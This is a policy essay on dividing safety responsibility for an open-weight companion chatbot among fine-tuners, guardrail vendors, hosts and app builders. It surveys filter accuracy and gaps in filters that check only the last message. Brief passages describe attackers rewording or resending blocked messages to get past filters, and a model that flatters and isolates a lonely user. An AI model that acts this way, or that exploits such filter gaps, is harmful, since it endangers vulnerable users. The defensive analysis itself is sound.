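The case that fine-tuners take on responsibility for a model's safety is fairly strong. Once somebody changes a model, the developer's test results no longer describe it. The fine-tuner chose the training data and decided to publish the result. Testing a popular fine-tune once is also much cheaper than having hundreds of companies discover the same fault separately.

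But the argument holds only if the change caused the failure, the fine-tuner could have found the problem, and others can identify the fine-tuner. Suppose the group behind Wren's model is really one hobbyist who posted it for free under a nickname and has never heard of the company.

Hacker and Holweg suggest in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that developers keep the base model and run the same tests on it to find the cause of a fault. If the base model behaves well, it is reasonable to attribute the fault to later changes. Open weights make this easy, because the company can download the original model and replay a simulated version of Dan's six weeks on both.

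However, the company also made its own changes later. When Ibrahim and colleagues told two models in the system prompt to be warm, without changing their weights, errors still increased, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. When the question contained a false belief, errors rose by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for the other. The company would therefore have to test both the original and the hobbyist's version, with and without Wren's instructions. If only the hobbyist's version with Wren's instructions fails, both the hobbyist and the company contributed. The original might fail as well. In tests by Lu and colleagues, an unmodified Qwen model promised a withdrawn user that it would stay forever.

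The obvious test would probably not have revealed the problem to the hobbyist. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, and all but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A conscientious hobbyist could run all of these checks, find nothing wrong, and publish a model that is much too ready to agree with sad users.

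A better test would simulate a lonely user over fifty turns. The hobbyist could reasonably be expected to think of this, since companion apps are an obvious use for a role-play model. The hobbyist could then have discovered that the model tends to agree with lonely people, but not how that tendency would play out in Wren, because Wren's instructions and Dan's history didn't exist yet.

Identifying the hobbyist is harder still. The company knows only the nickname on the download page. Methods for tracing a modified model to its base identify the base model's developer but not the person who modified it. Hacker and Holweg propose a public database of models and modifications, which would help identify businesses, but somebody who publishes under a nickname might never register. Dan can easily find out who sells the app.

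The hobbyist should therefore be responsible for testing the model's general tendencies and describing them honestly, but not for everything Wren says. The company chose a stranger's model for a product aimed at lonely people, and of the two, only the company can take Wren offline.

### Three fine-tunes in a row

Now suppose two more people changed the model before the company found it. After the hobbyist trained it for role-play, a second person made it warmer, and a third taught it to keep its replies short enough for a phone screen. Somebody then runs every version through 100 simulated conversations with a user who is withdrawing from his family. The original suggests talking to another person in 90 of them, the role-play version in 80, the warm version in 70, and the short-reply version in 20. (These numbers are invented.)

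The training for short replies seems to have caused the drop, but the earlier changes may have left the habit so weak that almost any further training would have removed it. If the third person had applied the same training to the original model, the result might have fallen only from 90 to 85. Someone could test this by repeating the short-reply training on the original model, but they would need data that the third person may not have published.

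Holding the last person to change a model responsible for its behaviour can also be unfair when their change helps. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about images. After a harmful fine-tune, the model invented a description unrelated to the picture, and a judge gave the reply a misalignment score of 95. After a further, harmless fine-tune, the reply was still judgmental and stereotyped, but the score fell to 55. The person who did the harmless training would then be responsible for a fault they had inherited and reduced. This is only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often later training helps.

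It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for the difference between the model they received and the one they passed on. The third person would then have to run the same test before and after training, and would see the score fall from 70 to 20. Even if they didn't know the cause, a drop that large is reason enough to fix the model, or at least warn people about it, before anyone builds a companion chatbot on it.

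### The European Commission's one-third rule

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission gives its answer in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

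Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). As a practical indicator, the European Commission treats the modifier as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of calculations used to train it.

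If a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the one-third threshold is 10²⁴ operations. A fine-tune that uses 10²⁰ operations reaches one ten-thousandth of that threshold, and three such fine-tunes in a row add up to less than one three-thousandth of it.

A fine-tune of that size can still have a large effect on safety. The warmth study trained its models on 3,667 pairs of messages in two passes. If each pair was 1,000 tokens long, training a 70-billion-parameter model this way would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a thirtieth of the operations needed for the fine-tune in the example.

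If the hobbyist doesn't know how much compute the developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it isn't. The model in the example would normally fall into the second category, so its threshold would drop from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²². The hobbyist's 10²⁰ would still be more than 300 times too small.

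Merging and quantisation fit this measure even less well, because they can change a model with little or no further training. The Commission acknowledges elsewhere in the guidelines that both make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

The Commission reasons that a modification using this much compute will probably change the model significantly. It made the threshold relative because the same training takes more compute on a larger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. It also concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which spares most developers an excessive burden. That aim is reasonable, because hobbyists shouldn't need legal help to publish an adapter.

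Lowering the threshold wouldn't necessarily help Dan. A fine-tuner who becomes a provider mainly has to document the modification, have a copyright policy for the new training data, and publish a summary of that data. Heavier safety duties apply only if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk. For other models, a fine-tuner could meet every requirement without testing how the model responds to lonely users.

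Hacker and Holweg discuss a draft of the rule that already contained the one-third threshold. They like its clarity, but argue that it is technically wrong to assume a small fine-tune makes little difference. They would keep the threshold and add a short assessment of what could go wrong. If the assessment revealed major risks, the modifier would become a provider however little compute the change had used. One of their examples is a chatbot that gives harmful or suicidal advice because its fine-tuning left out psychological warning signs.

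This would be a better test for a companion model, since a fine-tuner who spent a few minutes considering who uses role-play models would think of lonely people. It would also be less predictable, because two honest fine-tuners could disagree about whether a risk is major.

The rule doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. The European Commission gives the same threshold in its answers to common questions, but warns that the approach may change as the technology develops. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine* (Stan, 2026). The hobbyist behind Wren's model almost certainly isn't one of those providers.

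### What a fine-tuner could reasonably owe

Testing is still useful below a legal threshold. Hacker and Holweg propose that the developer test the base model in general conditions and the customiser test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. The hobbyist falls somewhere between these roles, having changed the model without knowing where it would be used. It would be sensible for the hobbyist to test the obvious uses and for the company to test Wren.

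For a role-play model, the hobbyist should run the same conversations before and after training. Some should include harmful requests, to check whether the model still refuses them. Others should involve a sad user with a mistaken belief, or a lonely one who keeps talking for fifty turns. Safety varies with the character the model plays, so the hobbyist should try several, including a possessive one. Somebody who only quantises a model could run a smaller set to check that rounding the weights hasn't changed the results. Somebody who merges two models should compare the merged model with both originals.

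The hobbyist should then publish the results with the weights, including any that got worse. On the download page, the hobbyist should name the exact version they started from, describe the training data, and say what they didn't test. In a chain of fine-tunes, each person should pass on the notes they received. Otherwise the company may learn that the last person trained the model to write shorter replies, but not that somebody else had trained it for warmth.

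The amount of testing expected of fine-tuners should depend on the likely harm and on who is doing the work. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that compliance duties should grow with the extent of the modification and the severity and likelihood of the harm, and that small businesses should have simpler options. A student who shares an experimental adapter with a few friends might only need to say clearly that it is untested. A business that sells a role-play model to companion apps should run the long conversations for every new version.

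Fine-tuners should also provide a way for people to report problems, and post a warning if they learn of a serious one. A hobbyist can't promise to maintain a free model for years, but can say on the download page when they have stopped maintaining it. If the hobbyist also discloses there that nobody has tested the model with vulnerable users, the eight-person company has to do that testing itself before it offers Wren to Dan.

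## What guardrail vendors cover and what they miss

The eight-person company relies heavily on the filter it pays for every month. Guardrails are fairly good at catching messages that are harmful in themselves, but much worse at catching harm that builds up over many messages, partly because they often check only one message at a time.

### Scores, policies and thresholds

Many current guardrails are AI models trained to classify text rather than reply to it. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the AI company Reflection released with open weights. It scores a user's message or a model's reply from 0 to 1 for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud, violence or self-harm. By default, it flags the text if any score reaches 0.5.

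A guardrail's policy is its list of forbidden content, with definitions. Iris learned its policy in training. Other open guard models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, follow a policy the customer writes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral by giving it a social network's rules and asking it ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm.

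A guardrail can't be relied on to catch harm that its policy leaves out. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists five categories (hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct), and none of the definitions mentions self-harm. Microsoft's *Text Operations* lists four categories for its Azure service, including self-harm. Neither list covers a companion chatbot that encourages a man to stop phoning his sister.

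*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested the Azure and Amazon guardrails on cases built from the EU's AI Act. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, Azure's filter averaged 0.002 and Amazon's 0.283. Azure's filter covers only four categories of offensive content, so this test is a poor measure of how well it does its own job. The results do show that a general safety filter doesn't cover every kind of violation.

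Customers can often add their own rules. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives the example of a guardrail that blocks any mention of heavy metal music. The company behind Wren could add a rule against replies that discourage a user from seeing other people, though it would have to test whether the guardrail recognises such replies.

The threshold is the confidence score at which the guardrail acts. A lower threshold catches more harm but also interrupts more harmless chats. Vendors don't label these settings consistently. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest setting and blocks content even when the classifier has low confidence that it is harmful. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, "High" is the most lenient setting and flags only near-certain violations. A company that moved from AWS to Google Cloud and kept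 its filter on "High" would therefore go from the strictest setting to the most lenient.

### How much of the chat a guardrail reads

A guardrail can check one message, a window of recent messages, or a whole conversation. Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* describes a compromise in which the customer sends the conversation so far, but the guardrail judges only the latest exchange. Some detectors use the earlier messages as context. Lakera expects the customer to have submitted those earlier messages when they were new.

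| Guardrail | What it judges | What it does with earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's Model Armor | One prompt or reply | Ignores them |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | One text of up to 10,000 characters | Reads them only if the app includes them in that text |
| AWS's Bedrock Guardrails | Every message in the request, by default | Judges them too, unless the app tags only newer ones |
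| Lakera's Guard | The latest exchange | Some detectors use them as context |
| Iris Content Guard | The latest request or reply | Uses them as context |

A guardrail that uses earlier messages as context still checks only whether the latest message breaks a rule. The context may help it determine whether "I'll do it tonight" refers to suicide or a chore, but Wren's "Stay up with me a while?" might pass even if the guardrail had processed all six weeks of messages.

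Builders can sometimes adapt a guardrail to read more than one message at a time. *TRACE* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, as scoring individual messages. The researchers gave the model the full conversation and told it to judge the last message by where the conversation was heading.

Software that connects an app to a guardrail can also limit what the guardrail reads. The plugin described in Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* sends Google's service only the last chat message by default. The one described in Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* checks only input by default, so it wouldn't check Wren's replies. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, abhisekmazumdar, a contributor to the web-publishing system Drupal, reported that two plugins received the whole chat history but checked only the final message.

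Builders can save money by sending a guardrail less of the conversation. A guardrail that checks the whole chat whenever a message arrives processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 messages over a 50-message chat, compared with 50 if it checks each message once. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the work. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, offers an option to check only the latest user message, partly to save money.

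Some builders screen the full conversation despite the extra processing. According to Parloa's *Inside Conversation Defense*, the company runs Azure's filter before and after every model call, and its own guard model on the full history at every turn. It added the guard model to catch manipulation that becomes visible only across several messages.

### Tests of accuracy

Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with seven other open models, including four guard models. They first recorded how many harmless requests each model flagged at its default setting. They then adjusted each model to flag no more than 5% of harmless items and measured how much harm it still caught.

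| Guard model | Harmless requests flagged by default | Harmful requests caught at the 5% limit | Harmful replies caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 11.6% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 4.8% | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5.1% | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 29.3% | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| Shieldstral | 17.4% | 40.4% | 65.7% |

Iris wins easily, but Reflection wrote the test and the policy behind it, and had trained Iris on that policy. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Shieldstral's average F1 was slightly higher than Iris's (0.819 against 0.816). Iris scored higher only after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy. The default false-alarm rates may be more useful to a buyer than the ranking, because they show how much the products differ before anyone adjusts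 them.

Cisco, which sells a rival product, tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against them 78.57% and 91.84% of the time, but these figures don't measure how well the models filter other models' conversations.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports a more independent test of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for harms such as fraud and bullying. A firm engaged by Tuteliq paid for the study, but Tuteliq had no editorial control. In English, the service missed about one in nine harmful cases and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. Across all the languages tested, it caught 92.7% of harmful single messages but only 87.7% of harmful conversations, and its false-alarm rate was three times as high for conversations.

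It caught only 58.8% of cases of love bombing, one of its weakest results. Love bombing means overwhelming a person with affection, often to gain control over them. This is probably the closest category to Wren's behaviour, though the sample was small and the cases were about human manipulators.

When harm is rare, most of a filter's alerts can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful and a filter has the error rates Tuzhykov found in English. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag about 89 harmful ones and 129 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because Tuzhykov's harmless cases deliberately resembled harmful ones. But *PGuard* (2026), a test by a guardrail's own developers, found higher rates on real harmless traffic, where the guardrail's different versions flagged 3.69% to 5.05% of user messages and 2.32% to 2.80% of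 replies.

Fewer tests cover harm that accumulates over a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this harm by three conditions: the conversation as a whole breaks a policy, every message scores below the threshold when judged alone, and a detector that takes the history into account can still reach its own alert threshold.

Researchers gave two small guard models full transcripts of human-written attacks and harmless chats. Qwen3Guard ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 99.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for Llama Guard 3. However, the harmful and harmless chats came from different collections, so Qwen3Guard may partly have been telling the collections apart. Each chat also had only three user messages. The researchers' own conversation-level detector, trained only on synthetic conversations, ranked the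 harmful chat higher 91.9% of the time.

*Calling the Bluff* (2026) tested whether classifiers use the history they receive. It used 60 pairs of dialogues with identical last lines, where the earlier messages made one dialogue harmful and the other harmless. Even when given the full dialogues, no classifier judged both correctly in more than two pairs, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues. The test was small and exploratory, and the researchers labeled the dialogues themselves, but the results are a good reason to test a guardrail advertised as using "full context" before relying on it.

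### The odds over fifty messages

Suppose a filter misses 2% of harmful messages, and each miss is independent of the others. If a con artist sends 50 harmful messages, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that at least one gets through. If the filter also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, an innocent user has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm in a 50-message chat. At the lowest rates in *PGuard*, with 25 messages from each side, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 78%.

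In practice, a filter's errors are correlated. If it misses one message, it will probably miss others with similar wording. If it misses either all of a person's messages or none of them, the chance that any get through is only 2%. But an attacker who learns from each block can reword the next attempt, and may have a much better than 64% chance of getting a message through. Resending the same message may also work, because 3.2% of Tuzhykov's cases got different decisions across three identical runs. False alarms are correlated too, since somebody writing a crime novel will presumably trigger more than somebody discussing gardening.

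None of this arithmetic covers Dan's six weeks. The exponent in the first formula is the number of chances to miss a harmful message. If none of Wren's replies is harmful when judged alone, the exponent is zero and the formula gives a risk of 1 − 0.98⁰ = 0.

### What vendors promise

Vendors sometimes acknowledge their guardrails' limits in technical documents. Google Cloud lists the lack of conversation history among Model Armor's limitations. A component of Cisco's DefenseClaw can store the last ten turns of a session, but Cisco's *Multi-turn context* warns readers not to claim that its guardrail has a dedicated multi-turn detector. Ovalle and colleagues tell customers to treat Iris's 0.5 threshold as a starting point and choose their own using labelled samples of their conversations.

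Tuzhykov reports that Tuteliq's public model card lacks two things buyers need, a false-alarm rate for harmless text and results from outside testers. The card also describes a different version of the model from the one customers use through the API.

Licences and contracts usually give buyers much weaker guarantees than they might hope for. Reflection released Iris under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that provides software without a warranty and excludes most liability for damages. If the companion company downloads Iris for free and Iris misses a suicidal message, the company has no warranty to enforce under the licence. Apache 2.0 does allow anyone who redistributes the software to sell their own warranty, so a vendor could host Iris and guarantee a certain level of performance.

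A paid contract may add support and a commitment to keep the service running. But contracts for online services commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about what the customer paid over the previous year. A customer that pays $300 a month could recover at most $3,600 under such a cap, which would cover little of the cost of a lawsuit over a user's death. A small customer might do better to ask for advance notice of changes and a written statement of how much of each conversation the vendor checks.

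### When the vendor failed and when the builder did

Suppose a reply from Wren that openly encourages self-harm reaches Dan. The vendor is at fault if it sold whole-conversation checking but checked only single messages, or if it broke the filter with an update. Tuteliq released new versions almost daily during Tuzhykov's study. After one release, the share of harmful cases the service caught rose from 90.5% to 94.3%, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 2.4%. Tuzhykov attributes the overall rise in detection to a change in the software around the model. A similar change could easily have made detection worse without the customer doing anything.

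A vendor's recommendations can also miss harmful cases that its risk scores distinguish from harmless ones. In Tuteliq's gambling category, the scores perfectly separated harmful from harmless English cases, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A customer who followed those recommendations would have had little reason to suspect that harmful cases were being missed.

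The company is at fault if it set the threshold too leniently, withheld history that the filter needed, or ignored the alerts. Model Armor, Google Cloud's service, has an "inspect only" mode, which logs violations but lets them through. Even in blocking mode, the customer's software has to carry out the block. The checks described in AWS's *Concepts* return scores and never block anything. If the company doesn't act on the results of a service like this, Dan will still read Wren's reply even if the guardrail correctly detects it.

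How a builder connects its safeguards also matters. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested a system that gathers evidence for an answer and then decides whether to release it. When they stopped passing that evidence to the final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, even though every safeguard was still in place. Their system handled single questions, but an app that doesn't pass its chat history to its filter could weaken the filter in a similar way.

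Fault is harder to assign for an ordinary miss. If the vendor honestly stated that its filter catches 89% of harmful replies, and this reply was among the other 11%, the vendor kept its promise. The company knew the error rate when it put the filter between Wren and lonely users, so it should have planned for misses. The maker of a connecting plugin may share the fault, as Salesloft did in the Drift thefts. But Kong documents its last-message default, so the company could have found and changed it.

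### Does buying a filter make others do less?

A vendor's filter may lead the model's developer and the company deploying the chatbot to do less safety work themselves. The developer can assume that builders will add guardrails, and the company may skip testing fifty-turn conversations because it already pays for protection. Doing less isn't always bad. For example, if the filter reliably catches requests for fraud scripts, the company has little need to build its own detector for them.

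A filter may lead people to stop doing work that it doesn't replace. A company that wrongly believes its filter covers Dan's six weeks may leave him worse off than a company with no filter and a worried employee who reads long conversations. But a busy team of eight may first learn from a filter's log that some of its users are in trouble. The risk is therefore a weak reason to go without a filter, though it is a good reason to demand accurate claims about coverage. The developer also can't use filters as an excuse to do less, because it can't know whether anyone downstream will install one.

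Before cutting back on other checks, the company should run six weeks of simulated conversation with Wren through the filter, using the same settings and amount of history as the live app. If the filter raises no alert by the sixth week, somebody at the company still has to watch for users like Dan.

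## What application builders and hosts are left to do

Even if the filter has raised no alert by the sixth week, the eight-person company can help Dan in ways nobody else in the chain can. It writes Wren's instructions, decides what she remembers, knows how long Dan has been talking, and can put things on his screen that the model didn't write. These controls exist only in the running app, so the model's developer can't build them into the weights.

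### Controls inside the conversation

The easiest control is the system prompt. The company could tell Wren to ask after Dan's sister and to sound glad when he goes out. If Li and colleagues are right that a model's attention to its instructions fades, this may work less well as the chat gets longer. But the app rebuilds the model's input for every message, so it can repeat instructions or add new ones, including some the model's developer could never have written. In the sixth week, for example, it could insert a note just before Dan's latest message, telling the model that he has stopped answering his sister's calls and that Wren should encourage him to ring her.

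Memory is harder to get right. If the app keeps feeding Wren's old endearments back to the model, the model may well produce more. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, makes application developers responsible for limiting an AI agent's memory to the data its task requires. That would partly suit Wren, but if the company deleted everything after a week, nobody could compare Dan's sixth week with his first. It might be better to keep the full history for safety checks and give Wren only a short list of facts, such as the sister's name.

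A limit on session length helps when a model gets worse within one long conversation. If the app closes the chat after an hour and starts the next one from a short summary, most of the old text disappears from the model's input. The limit does little for a user who comes back every night for six weeks. To help that user, the company would have to track their total time, and perhaps have the chatbot end the chat at one in the morning.

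An age check usually happens once, before anything has gone wrong, so it can't detect a slow change. But it determines which rules apply afterward. If Dan turned out to be fifteen, the company could refuse him a companion, or switch off romance and have an employee look at his chats sooner.

Crisis referral means directing a user to a helpline or other outside help. Models can't be relied on to suggest help, as the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues showed, but the app can show a helpline number beside the chat whatever the model writes. However, something has to trigger the referral, and Dan never mentions suicide. The company would need a milder referral for users who are withdrawing from other people.

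For now, a person probably also has to judge whether Wren is comforting Dan or harming him. The reviewer should read long stretches of the conversation instead of grading each message, since the clinicians in DistressBench hardly agreed when they labelled every turn. Human review is expensive. If the company had 20,000 users and its software flagged 1% of them each week, reading those 200 conversations at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours a week, more than a full-time job.

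Reviewers depend on logs, so the company should record the messages and which model version, system prompt and filter settings produced each reply. Otherwise reviewers may be unable to tell whether Wren or Dan changed.

Account suspension is a much better response to the con artist than to Dan. An app can count how often it refuses a user who keeps rewording a forbidden request, and respond more firmly each time. AWS Labs describes this approach for users who keep trying to get past guardrails. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) adds warnings, suspension and, in severe cases, reports to the authorities. But if the company suddenly suspended Dan, he would lose his main source of companionship just when he has stopped talking to his sister.

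A gradual response would be safer for Dan. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a five-level example for autonomous agents, ranging from automated guidance, through a pause for human review, to an emergency shutdown. Wren isn't much of an agent, but the company could use the lower levels. It might first change her instructions, then shorten Dan's sessions, then have an employee write to him.

### What a host can see and change

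The company currently rents machines and installs the model on them itself. Its host can measure traffic and load without reading anything, much as DigitalOcean knew the average length of Character.AI's requests. But the host may not know that the machines are running a companion chatbot. Its only strong option is to switch the machines off, which would take Wren away from every user at once.

The company could instead send its requests to a host that runs the model and offers it through its own interface. The host's software would then receive each request as readable text, including Wren's system prompt and any history the app sends. The host could add a guardrail, refuse a request, or close the company's account. Partnership on AI therefore wants such hosts to monitor use directly and enforce their terms. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open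 Foundation Model Value Chain*, suggest that these hosts may be able to monitor use much as application developers can.

That is probably true for fraud scripts, but much less so for Dan. The host receives requests from one business customer and can't easily tell which are Dan's unless the app labels them. To notice his withdrawal, it would have to store six weeks of requests and link them. It wouldn't normally know his age, and it couldn't show him a helpline outside Wren's replies.

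If the developer publishes corrected weights, however, a host that serves the model can install them for all its customers at once, which the developer can't do. AWS repairs its hypervisor in much the same way. This works only for versions that the host supplies. If the company uploaded the role-play version itself, somebody would still have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights. The host should also warn customers before installing new weights, because they could change how the customers' characters behave.

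The developer doesn't see the conversations under this arrangement either. AWS promises customers of Bedrock, its service for running AI models, that it never shares their inputs and outputs with the models' providers. It offers content safeguards, but customers configure them. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* assigns incidents in the service itself to AWS and those on the customer's side to the customer. If Wren harmed Dan while Bedrock was working normally, the eight-person company would presumably have to deal with it.

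### What the published charts assign

Several organisations have tried to adapt the cloud industry's responsibility charts to AI. The Coalition for Secure AI has perhaps the clearest aim. It wants every activity to have "exactly one accountable party", to stop companies from blaming one another after a failure. Its tables distinguish the accountable party from the responsible party, which carries out the work. Contributors included Meta and Anthropic, which develop models, and Cisco, which sells guardrails (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026).

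The coalition tells customers who run open models on rented infrastructure to "implement all guardrails and monitoring" and take complete responsibility for the model's safety. But two of the framework's tables assign some of that responsibility to the model provider. One, which lists who answers for different kinds of prompt, assigns "built-in guardrails" to the model provider in every type of cloud service, including rented infrastructure. The other makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and moderation, while the organisation using the AI is responsible for carrying them out and the application developer only gives support.

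The developer of Wren's model can't do that filtering because Wren's replies reach Dan without passing through the developer's machines. The company could send every reply to the developer for checking, but the developer would then be running a filtering service, and Dan would no longer have privacy from the developer.

The developer can't reasonably be held responsible for the company's filtering either, because it doesn't know whether the company has turned a filter on and can't make the company do so.

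More charitably, "built-in guardrails" could mean the refusals trained into the weights, or safety instructions that the developer publishes with them. The developer should be responsible for how well these work at release. But the company can leave out the instructions, and the role-play group may have trained away some of the refusals. The content-filtering table makes more sense for a service such as ChatGPT, where one company trains the model and runs the app.

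The coalition could fix this by splitting content filtering into two activities, each with exactly one accountable party. The developer would be accountable for the model's refusals and any guard model it releases, and the application builder for running a filter on the live conversation.

The framework has other inconsistencies. The coalition counts anyone who significantly modifies a model for distribution as a model provider, so the original developer and the role-play group may both qualify, and the tables don't specify which of them is accountable. A grid of service types also labels the same layers of rented infrastructure both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", although the legend defines the first as full customer accountability with no default controls from the provider and the second as ownership and operation by the provider.

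The coalition's worked example is much clearer. When an attack gets a chatbot to reveal personal data, the model provider is responsible for the model's known weaknesses and the application developer for the guardrails. Overall, the framework favours making the developer responsible for live filtering, but a developer who wanted to avoid that responsibility could cite the tables in defence.

Microsoft's rule is simpler, in that security duties generally belong to whoever performs the task. Microsoft builds safety systems into its managed platform and its finished products. According to its summary of its chart, customers who bring their own model to rented machines manage the security of the model, the data and the applications. This rightly makes whoever runs the model responsible for live filtering. But the chart divides duties only between Microsoft and the customer, so it leaves out a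 developer that trained the model and released it. The eight-person company could therefore be held responsible for training data it has never seen.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, allows duties to overlap. An earlier post on its blog, *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), proposed that businesses hosting their own models do all the prompt filtering. The association's newer *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) distinguishes five roles, from cloud provider to AI customer. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) calls on every role except the customer to filter inputs and outputs within its own scope. For application providers, that scope includes whatever users see. For model providers, it includes the model's outputs and API responses, according to the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*.

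Overlap helps because one filter may catch what another misses. But a developer that only publishes weights has no API responses to filter. Overlap also doesn't settle who should contact Dan, and each provider may assume another will.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together industry, academia and civil society, wrote its guidance specifically for open models. It names main and supporting actors for 15 measures, drawing on a workshop it held with GitHub in April 2024. It recognises that model providers can't decommission systems that others have built on released weights. For monitoring, it names both model providers and application developers as main actors but gives them different tasks. Model providers follow public forums and social media for signs of misuse, while application developers closely monitor how users interact with their apps.

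Both could do this work, so the guidance is more realistic for Wren than the coalition's tables. Its weakness is that it names two main actors without settling who is responsible for what neither covers. Srikumar and colleagues themselves warn that no one may take responsibility for some problems in these chains.

| Organisation | Who filters Wren's live replies | Who deals with a fault in the original weights |
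|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | The customer in its instructions, the model provider in one table | The model provider in its example, the customer in its list for rented infrastructure |
| Microsoft | The customer | The customer |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Every provider, within its own scope | Mainly the model provider |
| Partnership on AI | The application developer, partly with filters from the model provider | The model provider, before release |

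Three of these four organisations wrote mainly about security, and many of their examples involve attacks, data leaks or offensive content. A company that adopts one of the charts would still have to add a row for cases such as a user slowly withdrawing from his family.

### Why the builder should be the main owner

The application builder is the best choice for that row. The eight-person company has Dan's history, chose the model, the filter and the audience, and earns money from the product. It can also change Wren's instructions tonight. If the developer were the main owner, it would have to ask the company for Dan's messages and then to change Wren. A host or filter vendor would need similar help.

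As the main owner, the builder is responsible for whether Wren is safe over Dan's six weeks, even if others do part of the work. But the vendor should answer for any lies about what its filter checks, and the developer for any known faults it hid. Some governments also place legal duties on whoever offers a chatbot to the public, but the practical case for making the builder the main owner doesn't depend on those laws.

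One of four serious objections is that small teams lack the skill. Partnership on AI acknowledges that safety measures for a particular use can take a lot of resources, especially for smaller organisations. Microsoft advises that only organisations with deep expertise should build custom models. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations are adopting open-weight models for their lower cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks.

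Small companies should get help with safety, but responsibility for it shouldn't shift to somebody who can't see the conversation. A small company could move to a host that turns guardrails on by default, pay a clinician to write its rules for contacting users, or offer a simpler product without long-term memory. If it can't do any of these, it probably shouldn't sell companionship to lonely people. The duty should also depend more on the number of users than the number of employees, since eight people can run an app that reaches many thousands. This would keep some small products off the market, including a few that might have helped lonely people.

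Another objection is that the builder may be best placed to notice the behaviour it should prevent but have the least incentive to look, because it may profit from that behaviour. Dan is one of the company's heaviest users, so a check that finds people like him will also tend to find its best customers.

Moving the duty to another company wouldn't necessarily remove this conflict. A host that charges by the amount of text also earns more when Dan stays up late. A developer that gives its weights away has less to gain from his late nights but can't see them. It would be better to leave the duty with the builder and let outsiders check its work. Partnership on AI suggests that companies publish regular reports with total figures for usage and violations, and protect employees who report problems. For a companion app, the reports could include how many users talk for more than three hours a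 day and how often staff step in. A company could still choose flattering figures, so voluntary reports won't be enough if it doesn't want to find people like Dan.

Privacy is a harder objection, because Dan may be confiding in Wren because he thinks no person is reading. The company already stores his messages so that Wren can remember them, but storing them is different from letting employees read them. Security standards differ on how much to log. HITRUST, a security standards organisation, requires logs of the exact input and output, the user's account and the time. In the AI standard from OWASP, a software security foundation, the chapter on logging, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)* in the Japanese edition, calls for logs of users, sessions, text length and filter decisions, but not the messages themselves by default.

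From those limited logs, the company could see that Dan's chats had grown from twenty minutes in the evening to four hours after midnight, but not that he had stopped answering his sister's calls. It also couldn't distinguish him from a night-shift nurse who likes to talk after work. It could still use the logs to decide whose conversations its software should examine more closely, and let an employee read the messages only if that check also raised concern. The company should explain this to Dan when he signs up.

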